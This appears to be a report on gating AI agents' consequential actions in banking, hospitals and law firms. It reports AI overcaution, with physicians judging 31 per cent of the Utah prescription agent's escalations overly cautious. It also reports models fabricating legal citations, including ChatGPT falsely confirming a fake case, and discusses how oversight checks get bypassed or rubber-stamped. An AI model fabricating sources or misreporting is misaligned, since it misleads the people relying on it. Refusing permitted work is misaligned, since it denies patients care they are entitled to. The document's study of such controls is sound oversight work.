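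Each part of the boundary can be tested, and the agent can fail. The claim that people review its actions before approving them fails if the logs show reflexive acceptance. The claim that it can take only permitted actions fails if its credentials allow others. The claim that controls are in place fails if one of them exists on paper but not in the running system. Knight's $2 million account limit would have failed a test of whether it could block an order.

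Hsu and colleagues define three levels of assurance. For an Asserted Profile, the bank compiles its own evidence. A Validated Profile also requires tests of the agent in the bank's own environment, and a Verified Profile requires a qualified outside assessor to run those tests. A regulator should give an Asserted Profile little more weight than the bank's word, but it could still show which agents the bank has and what the bank believes they can do.

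A Profile can also become invalid before it expires. A new model, an extra tool, broader credentials or a weaker control can void it or narrow what it covers. This could be hard to manage at a bank like BNY, where 20,000 employees are building agents on a shared platform, according to Hsu and colleagues. They propose giving such a platform a separate Profile that sets a ceiling on what any of its agents can do. If one agent exceeds the ceiling, the Profiles of all the agents that depend on it become void.

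The proposal is a working draft from September 2026. Three of its six authors are affiliated with MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks and may have an interest in a common standard. A Profile also does not directly cover fairness or legal compliance. The lender could get a valid Profile by limiting the KYC system's domain to applicants with two contact channels, while still turning away one legitimate applicant in nine.

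## Healthcare

A hospital can't take back a dose once a patient has received it, but withholding a needed dose can be just as dangerous. A gate on medication orders therefore has to prevent late orders as well as wrong ones.

### An antibiotic order

Suppose an agent on a hospital ward prepares an order for a 70-year-old man who caught pneumonia during his stay. It proposes 4.5 grams of piperacillin–tazobactam, a penicillin-family antibiotic, given into a vein every six hours.

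| Requirement | For the antibiotic order |
| --- | --- |
| Release artifact | Names the patient, drug, dose, route, times and end date, refers to his allergy list and latest kidney test, and carries the prescriber's signature |
| Gateway | The hospital's ordering system, which checks the artifact before it sends the order to the pharmacy and the ward |
| Evidence record | Keeps the agent's proposal, the versions of the allergy list and test it relied on, the rules in force and the prescriber's decision |
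| Reconciliation | Compares the order with the administration record, in which nurses document every dose |

The kidneys remove this drug from the body, so the right dose depends on how well they work. Doctors often estimate this from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. For men, the Cockcroft–Gault formula gives the estimate in millilitres per minute:

`clearance = (140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × creatinine in mg/dL)`

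If the patient weighs 72 kilograms and his creatinine is 1.0, his clearance is 70 and he can have the full dose. If the next morning's test shows 2.0, his clearance has fallen to 35. For this kind of pneumonia, the US label reduces each dose to 3.375 grams at that level, so an order based on the previous day's test would give him too much. The formula also assumes creatinine is stable. When it doubles overnight, the true clearance may be below 35, so the gateway should send the order to a clinician instead of just accepting a smaller dose.

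A kidney test becomes outdated with age, but the allergy list could stay correct for years and then change in a minute, when the patient's daughter mentions that penicillin once made his throat swell. The release artifact therefore needs an age limit for the kidney test and a version number for the allergy list. The prescriber should sign a statement that she is ordering this treatment for this patient, since a signature on the agent's summary might mean only that she had read it.

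Unlike an insurance payout, one medication order has many effects. A single-use grant stops the agent from placing the order twice, but the order itself calls for four doses a day. If the patient's kidneys deteriorate after the second dose, the gateway has already used the grant and the order is still active. The hospital therefore has to check the evidence again before each dose, or have every relevant test result trigger a review of the order.

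The administration record is also less independent than a bank's ledger. Hospitals often buy it from the same supplier as the ordering system, and it contains what a nurse entered, which may differ from what the patient received. A missing dose needs prompt attention because the patient may have refused it, a doctor may have stopped it, or staff may have forgotten it.

### Retry, escalate, defer or stop

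*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a *Runtime Assurance Contract*, a set of rules for how evidence changes what an agent may do. In one example, an agent prepares a medication order from an outdated list of the patient's medicines. The system must retry with a current list, then escalate the order, because the contract requires review by a clinician with the right credentials. If no such clinician can respond by the deadline, the system must either defer the order, holding it in a safe state, or stop. It must not approve an order because the review queue is too long.

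As in EBL-Core, an approval lapses if the facts, rules or order change, but not when the clinician's shift ends. Every mandatory check must also pass, and an unknown result counts as a failure.

Some systems instead add up weighted warnings and refuse an action only when the total reaches a threshold. Zabolotnii takes one set of weights and a threshold from a software vendor's documentation. Applied to medication orders, they might give 0.45 for an allergy conflict, 0.30 for an old kidney test and 0.25 for a duplicate order, with refusal at 0.6. An order with only an allergy conflict would then go ahead. Zabolotnii proves that, for yes-or-no warnings that can each occur alone, the threshold must be no higher than the smallest weight, here 0.25, for this method to always give the same decision as refusing on any single warning.

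The tests used computer code and made-up cases, so they provide no evidence about patient safety. The full version of the contract made no mistakes in 18 scripted sequences, as expected, since Zabolotnii wrote both the rules and the sequences. A version that accepted old approvals after the facts or rules had changed made five mistakes, and one that assumed a reviewer was always available made two.

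A harder test used 124 cases written by an AI model that hadn't seen the software behind the checks. The checks let through 35 of the 79 cases they should have stopped. Zabolotnii attributes 16 of these to gaps in the checks and the rest to the test set-up or to hazards the checks did not cover. A weighted score with a well-chosen threshold let through the same 35 because it used the same checks. Strict rules likewise won't catch a dangerous drug combination if the hospital's software has no record of it.

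### Bar-code checks at the bedside

Many hospitals already have a gate just before a patient receives a drug. A nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's package, and software compares both with the order. If either doesn't match, the software raises an alert.

*Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (2010), by Poon and colleagues, reports on an academic medical centre that introduced bar-code scanning and an electronic administration record. Before and after the change, observers watched nurses on the units give 14,041 doses, and the researchers reviewed 3,082 transcribed orders.

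| Type of error | Without the system | With the system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors in giving a drug, except timing | 11.5% | 6.8% |
| Potentially harmful errors, except timing | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Errors in copying an order | 6.1% | 0% |

Timing errors also fell by 27 per cent, but potentially harmful timing errors did not change significantly. Because the study used a before-and-after design, other improvements on the units over the same period could have contributed to the results. The harm figures are two clinicians' judgements of what an error could have done, not counts of injured patients. The copying errors probably disappeared because the electronic record made copying unnecessary, not because of the scanning.

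Even with the system, about one dose in 15 involved an error other than timing. One reason may be that nurses do not always use scanners as intended. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) identified 15 kinds of workaround in a study of five hospitals. Some staff attached copies of patients' wristband codes to door frames, carts or their own belts. Others scanned one package several times instead of scanning each package in the dose. Nurses also sometimes documented a drug before the patient had taken it, so the record could be wrong if the patient never took it.

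The researchers identified 31 causes, including torn labels, chewed wristbands, flat batteries and emergencies. In one month at four of the hospitals, nurses documented about 308,000 doses, 10.3 per cent of them without a confirming scan of the drug.

Direct observation at other hospitals produced a much higher figure. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020) reports that 272 nurses at four Dutch hospitals used at least one workaround in 62.7 per cent of 5,793 administrations. The hospitals and definitions differed, but logs also miss some workarounds. If a nurse scans a copied wristband on a door frame, for example, the software records a successful check.

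The odds of a scanning workaround were 5.6 times as high on shifts with six or more patients per nurse as on shifts with five or fewer, though the study was observational and can't establish that workload was the cause. Scanning itself may not take much extra time. *An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning* (Barakat and Franklin, 2020) compared two surgical wards in a UK hospital, and drug rounds did not appear to take longer on the ward that used scanning. The patient safety organisation ECRI included scanning workarounds in its top ten concerns for 2024, according to Outpatient Surgery's *Ideas That Work* (2024).

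### What carries over to agents

The 2010 results support checking an action against the actual patient and drug at the last moment. The workarounds show that the reliability of such a check depends on where its inputs come from. An agent that reuses a patient number from earlier in its session is much like a nurse who scans a code on a door frame. The gateway should therefore get the patient's identity from the current chart rather than from the agent. A hospital should also expect staff to work around an agent's gate if the gate often breaks down or rejects good orders.

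The size of the improvement does not carry over to AI agents. Scanning catches mistakes such as picking up the wrong package, which a software agent can't make. An agent is more likely to write a wrong order, and scanning can't catch that because it checks the medication against the order. If the agent orders 4.5 grams when the patient needs 3.375, the scanner will accept the 4.5-gram dose.

### HIPAA, Part 11 and the FDA

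Three US texts often appear in claims that an agent's records are "compliant", but none of them requires everything in an evidence record.

| Text | Where it applies | What it says |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Health plans, most healthcare providers and the firms that handle patient data for them | Systems with electronic patient information need audit controls that record and examine activity |
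| 21 CFR Part 11 | Electronic records that rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) require, such as those from drug trials and manufacturing | Systems need time-stamped audit trails that preserve earlier entries, and signatures must show the signer's name, the time and the meaning |
| FDA guidance on clinical decision support, January 2026 | Software that helps health professionals make decisions | It explains which software the law excludes from the definition of a medical device |

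The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires a firm to keep its security policies for six years, along with records of any action or assessment that the Security Rule requires it to document. This requirement does not set a retention period for every line of an audit log, though vendors sometimes overstate its scope. HIPAA's audit controls also don't require a hospital to record why an agent proposed a drug, although the hospital may need that information for other reasons.

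Part 11 would not normally cover the antibiotic order, because FDA rules don't require a ward to keep that record. It could apply if the man were in a drug trial. Part 11 requires a signature to state its meaning, such as review or approval, which is close to the typed approvals that Liu proposes.

The decision-support exclusion depends partly on whether a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. An agent that suggests an antibiotic to a doctor might qualify, but one that places the order without review does not, though this alone does not determine how the FDA will treat it. In August 2026, the agency opened a discussion on how to assess and monitor medical devices that use generative AI, according to an article on Mondaq, a legal information site.

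### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing an AI agent that renews prescriptions, run by the company Doctronic under an agreement with the state. Patients show photo ID and answer a chatbot's questions about symptoms, other drugs and changes in their medical history, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). The agent can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but can't start a drug or change a dose. The list of drugs it can renew originally had 192 drugs for chronic conditions, as *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports, and excludes controlled substances.

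In the first phase, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches a pharmacist. In the second, the agent can send renewals directly. The original plan allowed this after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state now requires 250 in each group of medicines and its own approval, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The state also removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the programme. Accounts differ on how many renewals are checked after the agent sends them. Healthesystems describes a physician checking all renewals for the next 1,000 patients, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes checks on a 10 per cent sample.

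A physician's name appears on every prescription in both phases, but in the second phase it may mean only that the physician approved the protocol the agent follows. Wang would class the later review as observe-only, because it can't stop a renewal the agent has already sent. The pharmacist, who can still hold a prescription and refer it to a physician at the company, becomes the last human check before the patient gets the drug.

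Fierce Healthcare reports results for the first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. For the other 9 per cent, they asked for more information, and a second physician looked at the case. At least one physician approved 97 per cent of the recommended renewals. Physicians considered 31 per cent of the agent's escalations for clinical reasons to be overly cautious.

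The 97 per cent figure is generous because a second physician could turn an initial objection into an approval, but nobody gave the initial approvals a second look. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and the state has since started an independent review. Like other reviewers, the physicians may have been too ready to accept the agent's suggestions. In January 2026, a state spokesperson told Axios that Doctronic's data showed more than 99 per cent agreement with doctors, well above the 91 per cent reported for the pilot's first five months.

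About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. An outside team had found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate manipulation, and the office said it did not yet have strong evidence of benefits. Physicians were still authorising every renewal, so the lack of reported incidents does not show how safe the agent would be without their approval.

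The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly reports on accepted and denied prescription renewals, physicians' agreement with those decisions, and complaints, plus a random sample of cases. Its reporting terms do not list a comparison with pharmacies' dispensing records. Without such a comparison, the state could miss a prescription that Doctronic's system sent but the company did not report.

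Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot in April 2026, saying it had learned of the programme only after launch. The state declined and set up a joint working group with the board. The agreement waives only certain state rules, so patients can still sue and federal law still applies. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's first term ended in October 2026, and an extension needs a new decision from the state.

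In October 2026, Utah let another company, Nolla Health, use AI to issue first prescriptions for acne, limited to eight creams and gels. Physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued, and those for the next 400 in weekly reviews afterwards. They then check at least 10 per cent each month, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that, to advance a phase, the system must match physicians' decisions at least 95 per cent of the time and miss no *hard stops*. These are cases it must pass to a physician because the patient does not qualify for the drug.

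A small sample gives little evidence that the system meets the second condition, even though the condition sounds strict. Suppose ten of the first 100 patients should trigger a hard stop and the system catches all ten. A system that missed 26 per cent of such cases would still do this about one time in 20, since 0.74 to the tenth power is about 0.05. Testing the system on a larger set of made-up patients who should not get the drug would give better evidence.

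### Prior authorisation

In the US, health insurers often require *prior authorisation*, which means they must agree to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. Software can compare a request with the insurer's criteria and approve it within seconds, but the rules for denials are stricter. Since January 2025, California has allowed health plans to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity only if a licensed physician or another competent health professional makes the decision. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover many older Americans, require a suitably qualified clinician to review such a denial before the plan issues it.

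An insurer's gate for these decisions therefore has to work the opposite way from its gate for payouts. The agent can approve a scan that meets the criteria, but the gateway must escalate a proposed refusal. A patient whose request is held goes without the scan in the meantime, so the gate needs a deadline and enough clinicians to meet it. The record should show when the request arrived and who decided it.

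Requiring a clinician's decision does not ensure careful review. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. Those claims were for care that patients had already received, but a prior-authorisation system could work the same way, with software selecting the refusals and a doctor signing them in batches. An auditor should therefore check whether the clinician opened the patient's file, how long the review took, and how often clinicians overturn the software's proposals.

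### An urgent order while the gate is down

Suppose the man with pneumonia develops septic shock, a life-threatening response to infection, at three in the morning while the gateway is out of service. International guidelines recommend giving antibiotics within an hour. Deferring the order only makes sense if there is a safe state in which to wait, and this patient has none. Zabolotnii acknowledges that failing closed can cause harm by delaying care, but did not measure how often. The hospital needs an emergency override, often called *break-glass* access, which could work as follows:

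1. A clinician declares the emergency under her own name and gives a reason. The agent has no access to the override.
2. She authorises one dose for one patient, and the permission expires soon afterwards.
3. Staff carry out the checks that don't need the gateway. They read the wristband, ask the patient or his family about allergies, and have a second nurse confirm the drug and dose.
4. Staff record the dose on paper or on a separate computer.
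5. Someone who was not involved reviews the case the next day.

The override should skip only the checks that can't be done in time. Doctors generally give the first dose of such an antibiotic in full even when the kidneys are failing, so they can do without a new kidney test for an hour. They can't ignore a severe penicillin allergy, so the hospital should also keep a suitable alternative drug on the ward. The override also has to work without the failed software. If the emergency drug cabinet uses the same login server as the gateway, a failure of that server will disable the override along with the gateway.

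Restarting the gateway creates another risk, because the agent's original order may still be in the queue. If the gateway releases it at four o'clock, the patient could get a second dose an hour after the first. Staff must enter the emergency dose before the gateway releases any waiting orders. That dose changes the facts behind the earlier approval, so the approval lapses under the principle that Bhadane and colleagues apply to payouts.

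HIPAA requires a procedure for obtaining necessary patient information in an emergency, but this covers only access to records and does not authorise anyone to order a drug. The hospital has to write its own rule for emergency drug orders. The next day's reviewer should judge the clinician by what she knew at the time, or staff may hesitate to use the override when a patient needs it. The reviewer should also look for patterns in how staff use the override. For example, if one ward uses it ten times as often as similar wards, its staff may be avoiding the normal checks, or its scanners may be broken.

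Utah has kept emergency and acute care out of its AI pilots, but a refused prescription renewal can still leave someone without a daily medicine. When Doctronic's agent turns down a request, the patient can get a code for a free video consultation with a doctor.

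## Legal work

Research and drafting change nothing outside a law firm until someone files, serves or sends the result. The firm therefore needs to gate those steps, as well as the release of documents to an opponent and payments out of clients' money.

### Acts with outside effects

| Act | Effect | System of record | Can the firm undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filing a document with a court | The court and usually the public can read it, and the other side's time to respond may start | The court's docket | It can ask to correct or withdraw the document, but others may have read it |
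| Serving a document | The recipient has formal notice, often with a deadline | Proof of service | Rarely |
| Sending an offer to the other side | The client may be bound if the other side accepts | Both sides' email servers | Only before acceptance |
| Disclosing documents | The opponent learns what they contain | The list of documents sent, and the opponent's copy | A court may order their return, but the opponent may remember them |
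| Paying out client money | Money leaves an account the firm holds for clients | The bank's ledger | Only if the recipient or the bank returns it |

Disclosure shows why the gate belongs at the last step. *Disclosure In England And Wales* (Thomas, 2026) lists sorting documents, reviewing them for privilege and applying redactions as possible uses of generative AI. If an agent wrongly marks a lawyer's confidential letter as safe to disclose, a colleague can fix the mistake by correcting the label, but only before the agent uploads the letter to the opponent. The release artifact should therefore cover the exact set of files in the upload, with a hash for each.

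### One brief, from final text to docket

Suppose an agent prepares a brief opposing a motion to dismiss in a US federal court, due at midnight on Friday. The four requirements could work as follows:

1. The firm freezes the text, and software computes a hash of the final PDF and of each exhibit.
2. Software checks every citation and quotation against the source, and a lawyer reads the cited passages. Their findings go into a report that names the PDF's hash.
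3. The responsible lawyer reads the brief and the report, then approves that hash. The release artifact adds the court, the case number, the type of filing and the deadline.
4. The gateway, which holds the login for the court's filing system, confirms the hashes and submits the files.
5. The court's system returns a notice with a docket entry number, which the gateway adds to the evidence record.
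6. A separate program downloads the docket copy and compares it with the approved PDF.

Under Rule 5 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a filing made through a lawyer's electronic filing account counts as her signature if she authorised it and her name is in the signature block. An agent with her login and a general instruction to file whatever is due could submit a brief under her name that she has never read. Courts issue these accounts to individual lawyers, so the firm also has to check that the court allows software to use one.

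In the last step, the program has to compare the text and page images below the line that federal courts print across the top of the pages. That line gives the case number and filing date, and adding it changes the file's hash even when nobody has changed the brief, so comparing hashes alone isn't enough. The program should also search the docket for filings in the lawyer's name that have no release artifact.

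Deadlines change what the gateway should do when it cannot confirm a filing or verify a citation. If the connection drops ten minutes before a midnight deadline and the docket shows nothing, filing twice is usually a smaller mistake than not filing, whereas a second insurance payout costs money. Refusing the brief that late because of one doubtful citation could also lose the client the whole argument. The firm can avoid most such choices by freezing the text a day early. A lawyer can also remove a doubtful citation and approve the shorter version.

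### *Mata v. Avianca*

The second step addresses the best-documented failure of AI in legal work, citing cases that do not exist. This failure became widely known through Judge Castel's 2023 decision in *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit against an airline. The plaintiff's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a reply to the airline's motion to dismiss. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in the federal court hearing the case, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed and filed the document. LoDuca checked its style and grammar but read none of the cited cases, six of which were made up.

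Schwartz had looked for one of the six, "Varghese", and couldn't find it. He testified that he thought it might be unpublished or hard to access. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it said yes. The court fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing the fake cases and then standing by them. They also had to write to each judge named as an author of a fake opinion, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*.

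A rule requiring only a lawyer's signature would have let this document through, because LoDuca signed it. A release artifact requiring the full text of every cited case would have stopped it, because Schwartz had only excerpts from ChatGPT when he wrote it. His failed search would have counted as missing evidence.

An evidence record would have helped the judge afterwards, though it would not have prevented the filing. Schwartz submitted undated screenshots of his questions to ChatGPT. His first statement suggested that he had asked whether "Varghese" was real before relying on it, but he later said he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions. A log with reliable times would have shown when he asked. Reconciliation would have found nothing wrong, since the docket contained exactly what LoDuca had filed.

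### 2,334 cases

Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, maintains a database of court decisions about AI hallucinations in legal filings. It listed 99 cases in May 2025 (Hiltzik, 2025, *AI ‘hallucinations’ are a growing problem for the legal profession*) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The number of cases he logs each quarter has begun to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the first half or so of the fourth. He attributes the fall largely to better AI models and does not consider the total high.

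The database can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI. It generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). Courts can take months to rule, so the counts for recent quarters may still rise. Some of the decline could also come from errors that are harder to notice.

The design of a gate depends on the kinds of error it must catch. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that LawDistrict, a company that sells legal forms, classified 3,609 errors. Fabricated citations made up 53 per cent, misrepresented cases 26 per cent and false quotations 20 per cent. Software can detect fabricated citations and false quotations, so a mechanical check might have caught nearly three-quarters of these errors. The share is probably lower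 once unnoticed errors are included, because a judge or opponent notices an invented case more easily than a subtle misreading of a real one. In 60 per cent of the US cases, the person responsible had no lawyer, and so no firm to run a gateway.

The firm should check every filing rather than rely on lawyers to say whether they used AI. Social Science Space notes in *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) that the tools named in court decisions include Grammarly, which many people use only for proofreading and may not think of as AI.

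### Three later sanctions decisions

In each of these US cases, someone had reviewed the document before it reached the court.

| Decision | What someone did check | What nobody checked | What would have caught the errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois state court, December 2025 | Other partners reviewed the brief | The cited cases | A database search for the invented case, a text comparison for the false quotations, and a lawyer's reading for the false holdings |
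| *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, New York, February 2026 | AI tools reviewed the brief three times | The citations, against a reliable source | A database search for the 14 invented cases |
| Louisiana federal court, May 2026 | A law clerk found false quotations in the first draft | The corrected draft | A new quotation check, tied to the final text's hash |

The Illinois lawyer knew that other partners would review her work, according to Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*. Lead counsel did not consider checking cases part of his final review. He argued that only one of 58 cited cases was false, but the opponents found 14 places where a case did not support the point it was cited for. The court fined the firm $50,000 and the lawyer $10,000. Typed approvals would have helped, because lead counsel's approval of the brief would not have counted as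 approval of its citations.

Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases cited in a brief in *Flycatcher* did not exist. The lawyer filed two more documents with fake citations, one of them in response to the judge's question about the first. The judge entered judgment against his client because of the lawyer's conduct. In October, she also ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

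After his clerk warned him of errors, the Louisiana lawyer asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented and fined him $1,000, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The clerk had checked only the earlier version. A gateway that compared hashes would have refused the new version until someone checked it.

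Last-minute work weakens the final check. In a Delaware case, a local lawyer said he had received a brief at the last minute, and he took responsibility for its false citations. The judge found that he and two colleagues had broken professional rules but fined only the colleagues, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

People submitted the documents in all these cases, so the cases only show what can be wrong with a draft. There is little evidence on how agents behave when they file or send documents themselves. An agent could file in the wrong case, attach a confidential exhibit or accept an offer without authority, and Charlotin's database is not designed to count these mistakes. A firm that wants to know how often its own agent makes them would first have to test it on a simulated court system.

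### What software can settle

The fake opinions in *Mata* contain several kinds of error, which call for different checks.

| Question | Can software settle it? | Example from Castel's decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the case exist at that citation? | Yes, with a complete database | The citation for "Varghese" leads to a different case, *J.D. v. Azar* |
| Does the opinion contain the quotation? | Yes, with the full text | "Varghese" quotes words that do not appear in *El Al v. Tseng*, a real Supreme Court case |
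| Is the decision still good law? | Partly; it can list later rulings, but a lawyer must judge their effect | A lawyer in an earlier case relied on a single decision without disclosing that a higher court had vacated it |
| Does the case support the proposition? | No, though it can flag suspicious cases | "Varghese" cites *Rimstat* in a discussion of bankruptcy stays, but the real *Rimstat* concerns sanctions against lawyers |
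| Does the argument serve the client? | No | Fake cases may deprive a client of arguments based on real ones |

The first check should look up the citation and docket number as well as the case name. Castel attached the fake "Varghese" opinion to his decision, so a search for its name may now find a genuine court document. A case missing from one database may still exist, so the gateway should treat "not found" as unresolved and hold the brief until someone obtains the opinion from the court or removes the citation.

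A quotation can match its source and still mislead. Castel cites a case in which a lawyer used so many ellipses that he misrepresented a court's holding. Each fragment of such a quotation would match the source, so software should show the lawyer the omitted words.

The check also has to use the underlying database, because an AI research tool may itself be wrong. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found that specialised legal research tools hallucinated in 17 to 33 per cent of cases. Those tools have probably improved since the tests, but a direct lookup avoids the problem. Another model can help by flagging passages that don't seem to support the brief, as long as a lawyer still reads them.

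### Lawyers' duties in the United States

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a litigant without one, to sign every filing. By presenting a filing, the signer certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The duty continues when a lawyer later relies on the filing. Castel wrote that the case would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem soon after Avianca questioned their citations. A firm therefore needs a way to reopen an approval when an opponent or the court reports an error.

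Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association (ABA) issued in July 2024, applies lawyers' existing ethical duties to generative AI. It says the right amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. Firms must supervise how their staff use AI, and lawyers need a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type. The opinion is advisory, and each state sets its own binding rules. Its confidentiality advice also matters for the gate, because an outside logging service may receive the same client information as the AI tool.

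Some judges have added their own requirements. In 2023, Judge Brantley Starr in Texas began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output against a traditional source. The federal appeals court for the same region considered a similar rule but rejected it in 2024. Florida's courts adopted a rule in 2026 that instead requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited, as UNC Law Library reports. Florida's rule suits a gate better because software can check a citation but can't reliably detect whether a lawyer used AI.

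### England and Wales

Courts in England and Wales rely mainly on lawyers' existing duties. In *Ayinde* (2025), the leading case, the court ordered lawyers to pay wasted costs and referred them to their regulators over fake citations, according to Mondaq's *AI In The Courtroom*. In *Elden* (2026), a tax tribunal went further after receiving inaccurate case summaries. For the next hearing, it required the full judgment of every cited case, direct quotations, and a signed statement that someone had checked each fact, summary and reference. The release artifact for a brief should contain nearly the same evidence.

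The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil court procedure, published its final report on AI in court documents on 29 October 2026, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026). Its recommendations will not take effect until the rules change. The report proposes no general duty to disclose AI use in legal arguments, but recommends that each document name a legal professional who takes responsibility for it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Final Report On Use Of AI* (2026). A gateway could enforce this by refusing any document without a named lawyer's approval.

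The proposals on evidence are stricter. Most witnesses would have to declare that AI had neither generated nor influenced the substance of their statements, and experts would have to disclose any such use of AI. The Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents* gives the example of an employee who has an AI assistant turn notes about a failed software project into a polished account. The assistant might choose which events to emphasise or make a cause sound more certain. Comparing the final text with its hash can't reveal these changes, so an investigator would need the notes and earlier drafts.

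### Who can demand the drafts

Those notes and drafts may be confidential by law. In the US, *attorney–client privilege* protects confidential communications between clients and lawyers made to seek or give legal advice. The *work-product doctrine* protects material prepared for litigation, especially a lawyer's thinking. An agent's prompts often reveal a case's weak points, which gives an opponent good reason to request them.

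On 10 February 2026, two US courts reached different results on whether litigants' AI chatbot records were protected from disclosure. In *United States v. Heppner*, a man facing fraud charges had used Claude to write about his defence and later sent the documents to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection applied, because Claude is not a lawyer, Anthropic's terms allowed the company to disclose users' data, and the man had not acted at his lawyers' direction. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a woman representing herself hand over records of her ChatGPT use. He treated the chatbot as a tool and reasoned that she had not waived work-product protection because she had not disclosed her work to an opponent.

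The argument for disclosure is that privilege keeps relevant evidence from a court, so it should not extend to conversations that an AI company may keep and share. The argument against is that lawyers already store drafts on other companies' servers without losing protection, and that disclosure could let opponents read a party's strategy in its prompts. The federal rule on civil discovery also protects material that a party itself prepares for litigation. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Warner was acting as her own lawyer and Rakoff left open whether the result would change if a lawyer had directed the use of AI. Neither ruling binds other courts.

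Prompts that lawyers write themselves have a stronger claim to work-product protection. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a federal judge in California held that this protection covered the prompts lawyers had used to test ChatGPT before suing, except those that produced the results in their complaint. A law firm could also lose protection if it uses part of an agent's log to show that it checked a brief properly, because the opponent may then ask for the rest.

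The firm can reduce this risk by keeping two records. One would hold the filed document's hash, the result of each citation check, the approving lawyer's name and the time. The other would hold prompts, drafts and notes, with stricter access. However, work-product protection generally excludes records that a firm would have made anyway in the ordinary course of business. A log that the gateway writes for every filing may be such a record, so the firm should not put anything in it that an opponent must not see.

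### Orders to preserve

Once a person or firm reasonably expects a lawsuit, US law requires them to keep relevant evidence. A firm that normally deletes an agent's drafts after 30 days must suspend the deletion for that matter. The firm can still claim privilege to withhold the preserved drafts from the other side. If the firm loses electronic records because it did not take reasonable steps to preserve them, a court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. A court can impose the harshest penalties, such as losing the case, only if the firm intended to deprive the other side of the evidence.

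The AI provider may have its own copy of a user's chats. In May 2025, the court handling copyright claims against OpenAI by *The New York Times* and others ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had chosen to delete. The publishers argued that the chats could contain evidence of infringement, while OpenAI objected that the order overrode its users' privacy choices. The duty to keep new chats ended that September, but in January 2026 a judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

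A law firm whose agent used an affected service could therefore have deleted its prompts while OpenAI still had to keep the output. The order did not cover business customers whose agreements barred OpenAI from storing their data at all. A firm with such an agreement avoids leaving a copy with OpenAI, but it has only its own records to show what the agent received and wrote.

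## What gating costs and which actions justify it

Gating an organisation's agents takes computing time, staff time and engineering work, and it delays good actions. Researchers have measured the computing time best, but it is usually the smallest of these burdens.

### Machine delay

The time a check takes depends mainly on where it runs and whether it calls a language model. In March 2026, Uchibeke timed the Open Agent Passport as a cloud service and as a local program. Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, built a gateway into an experimental operating system and timed its fixed rules separately from the step where a model classifies each call as safe or dangerous. *aiAuthZ* reports the decision time of a gateway that runs on a different machine from the agent.

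| Check | Test setting | Added time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rules and an audit entry, inside the operating system | 64 harmless calls | 0.011 ms on average |
| Identity and policy decision on a separate gateway | The decision alone | At most 0.03 ms |
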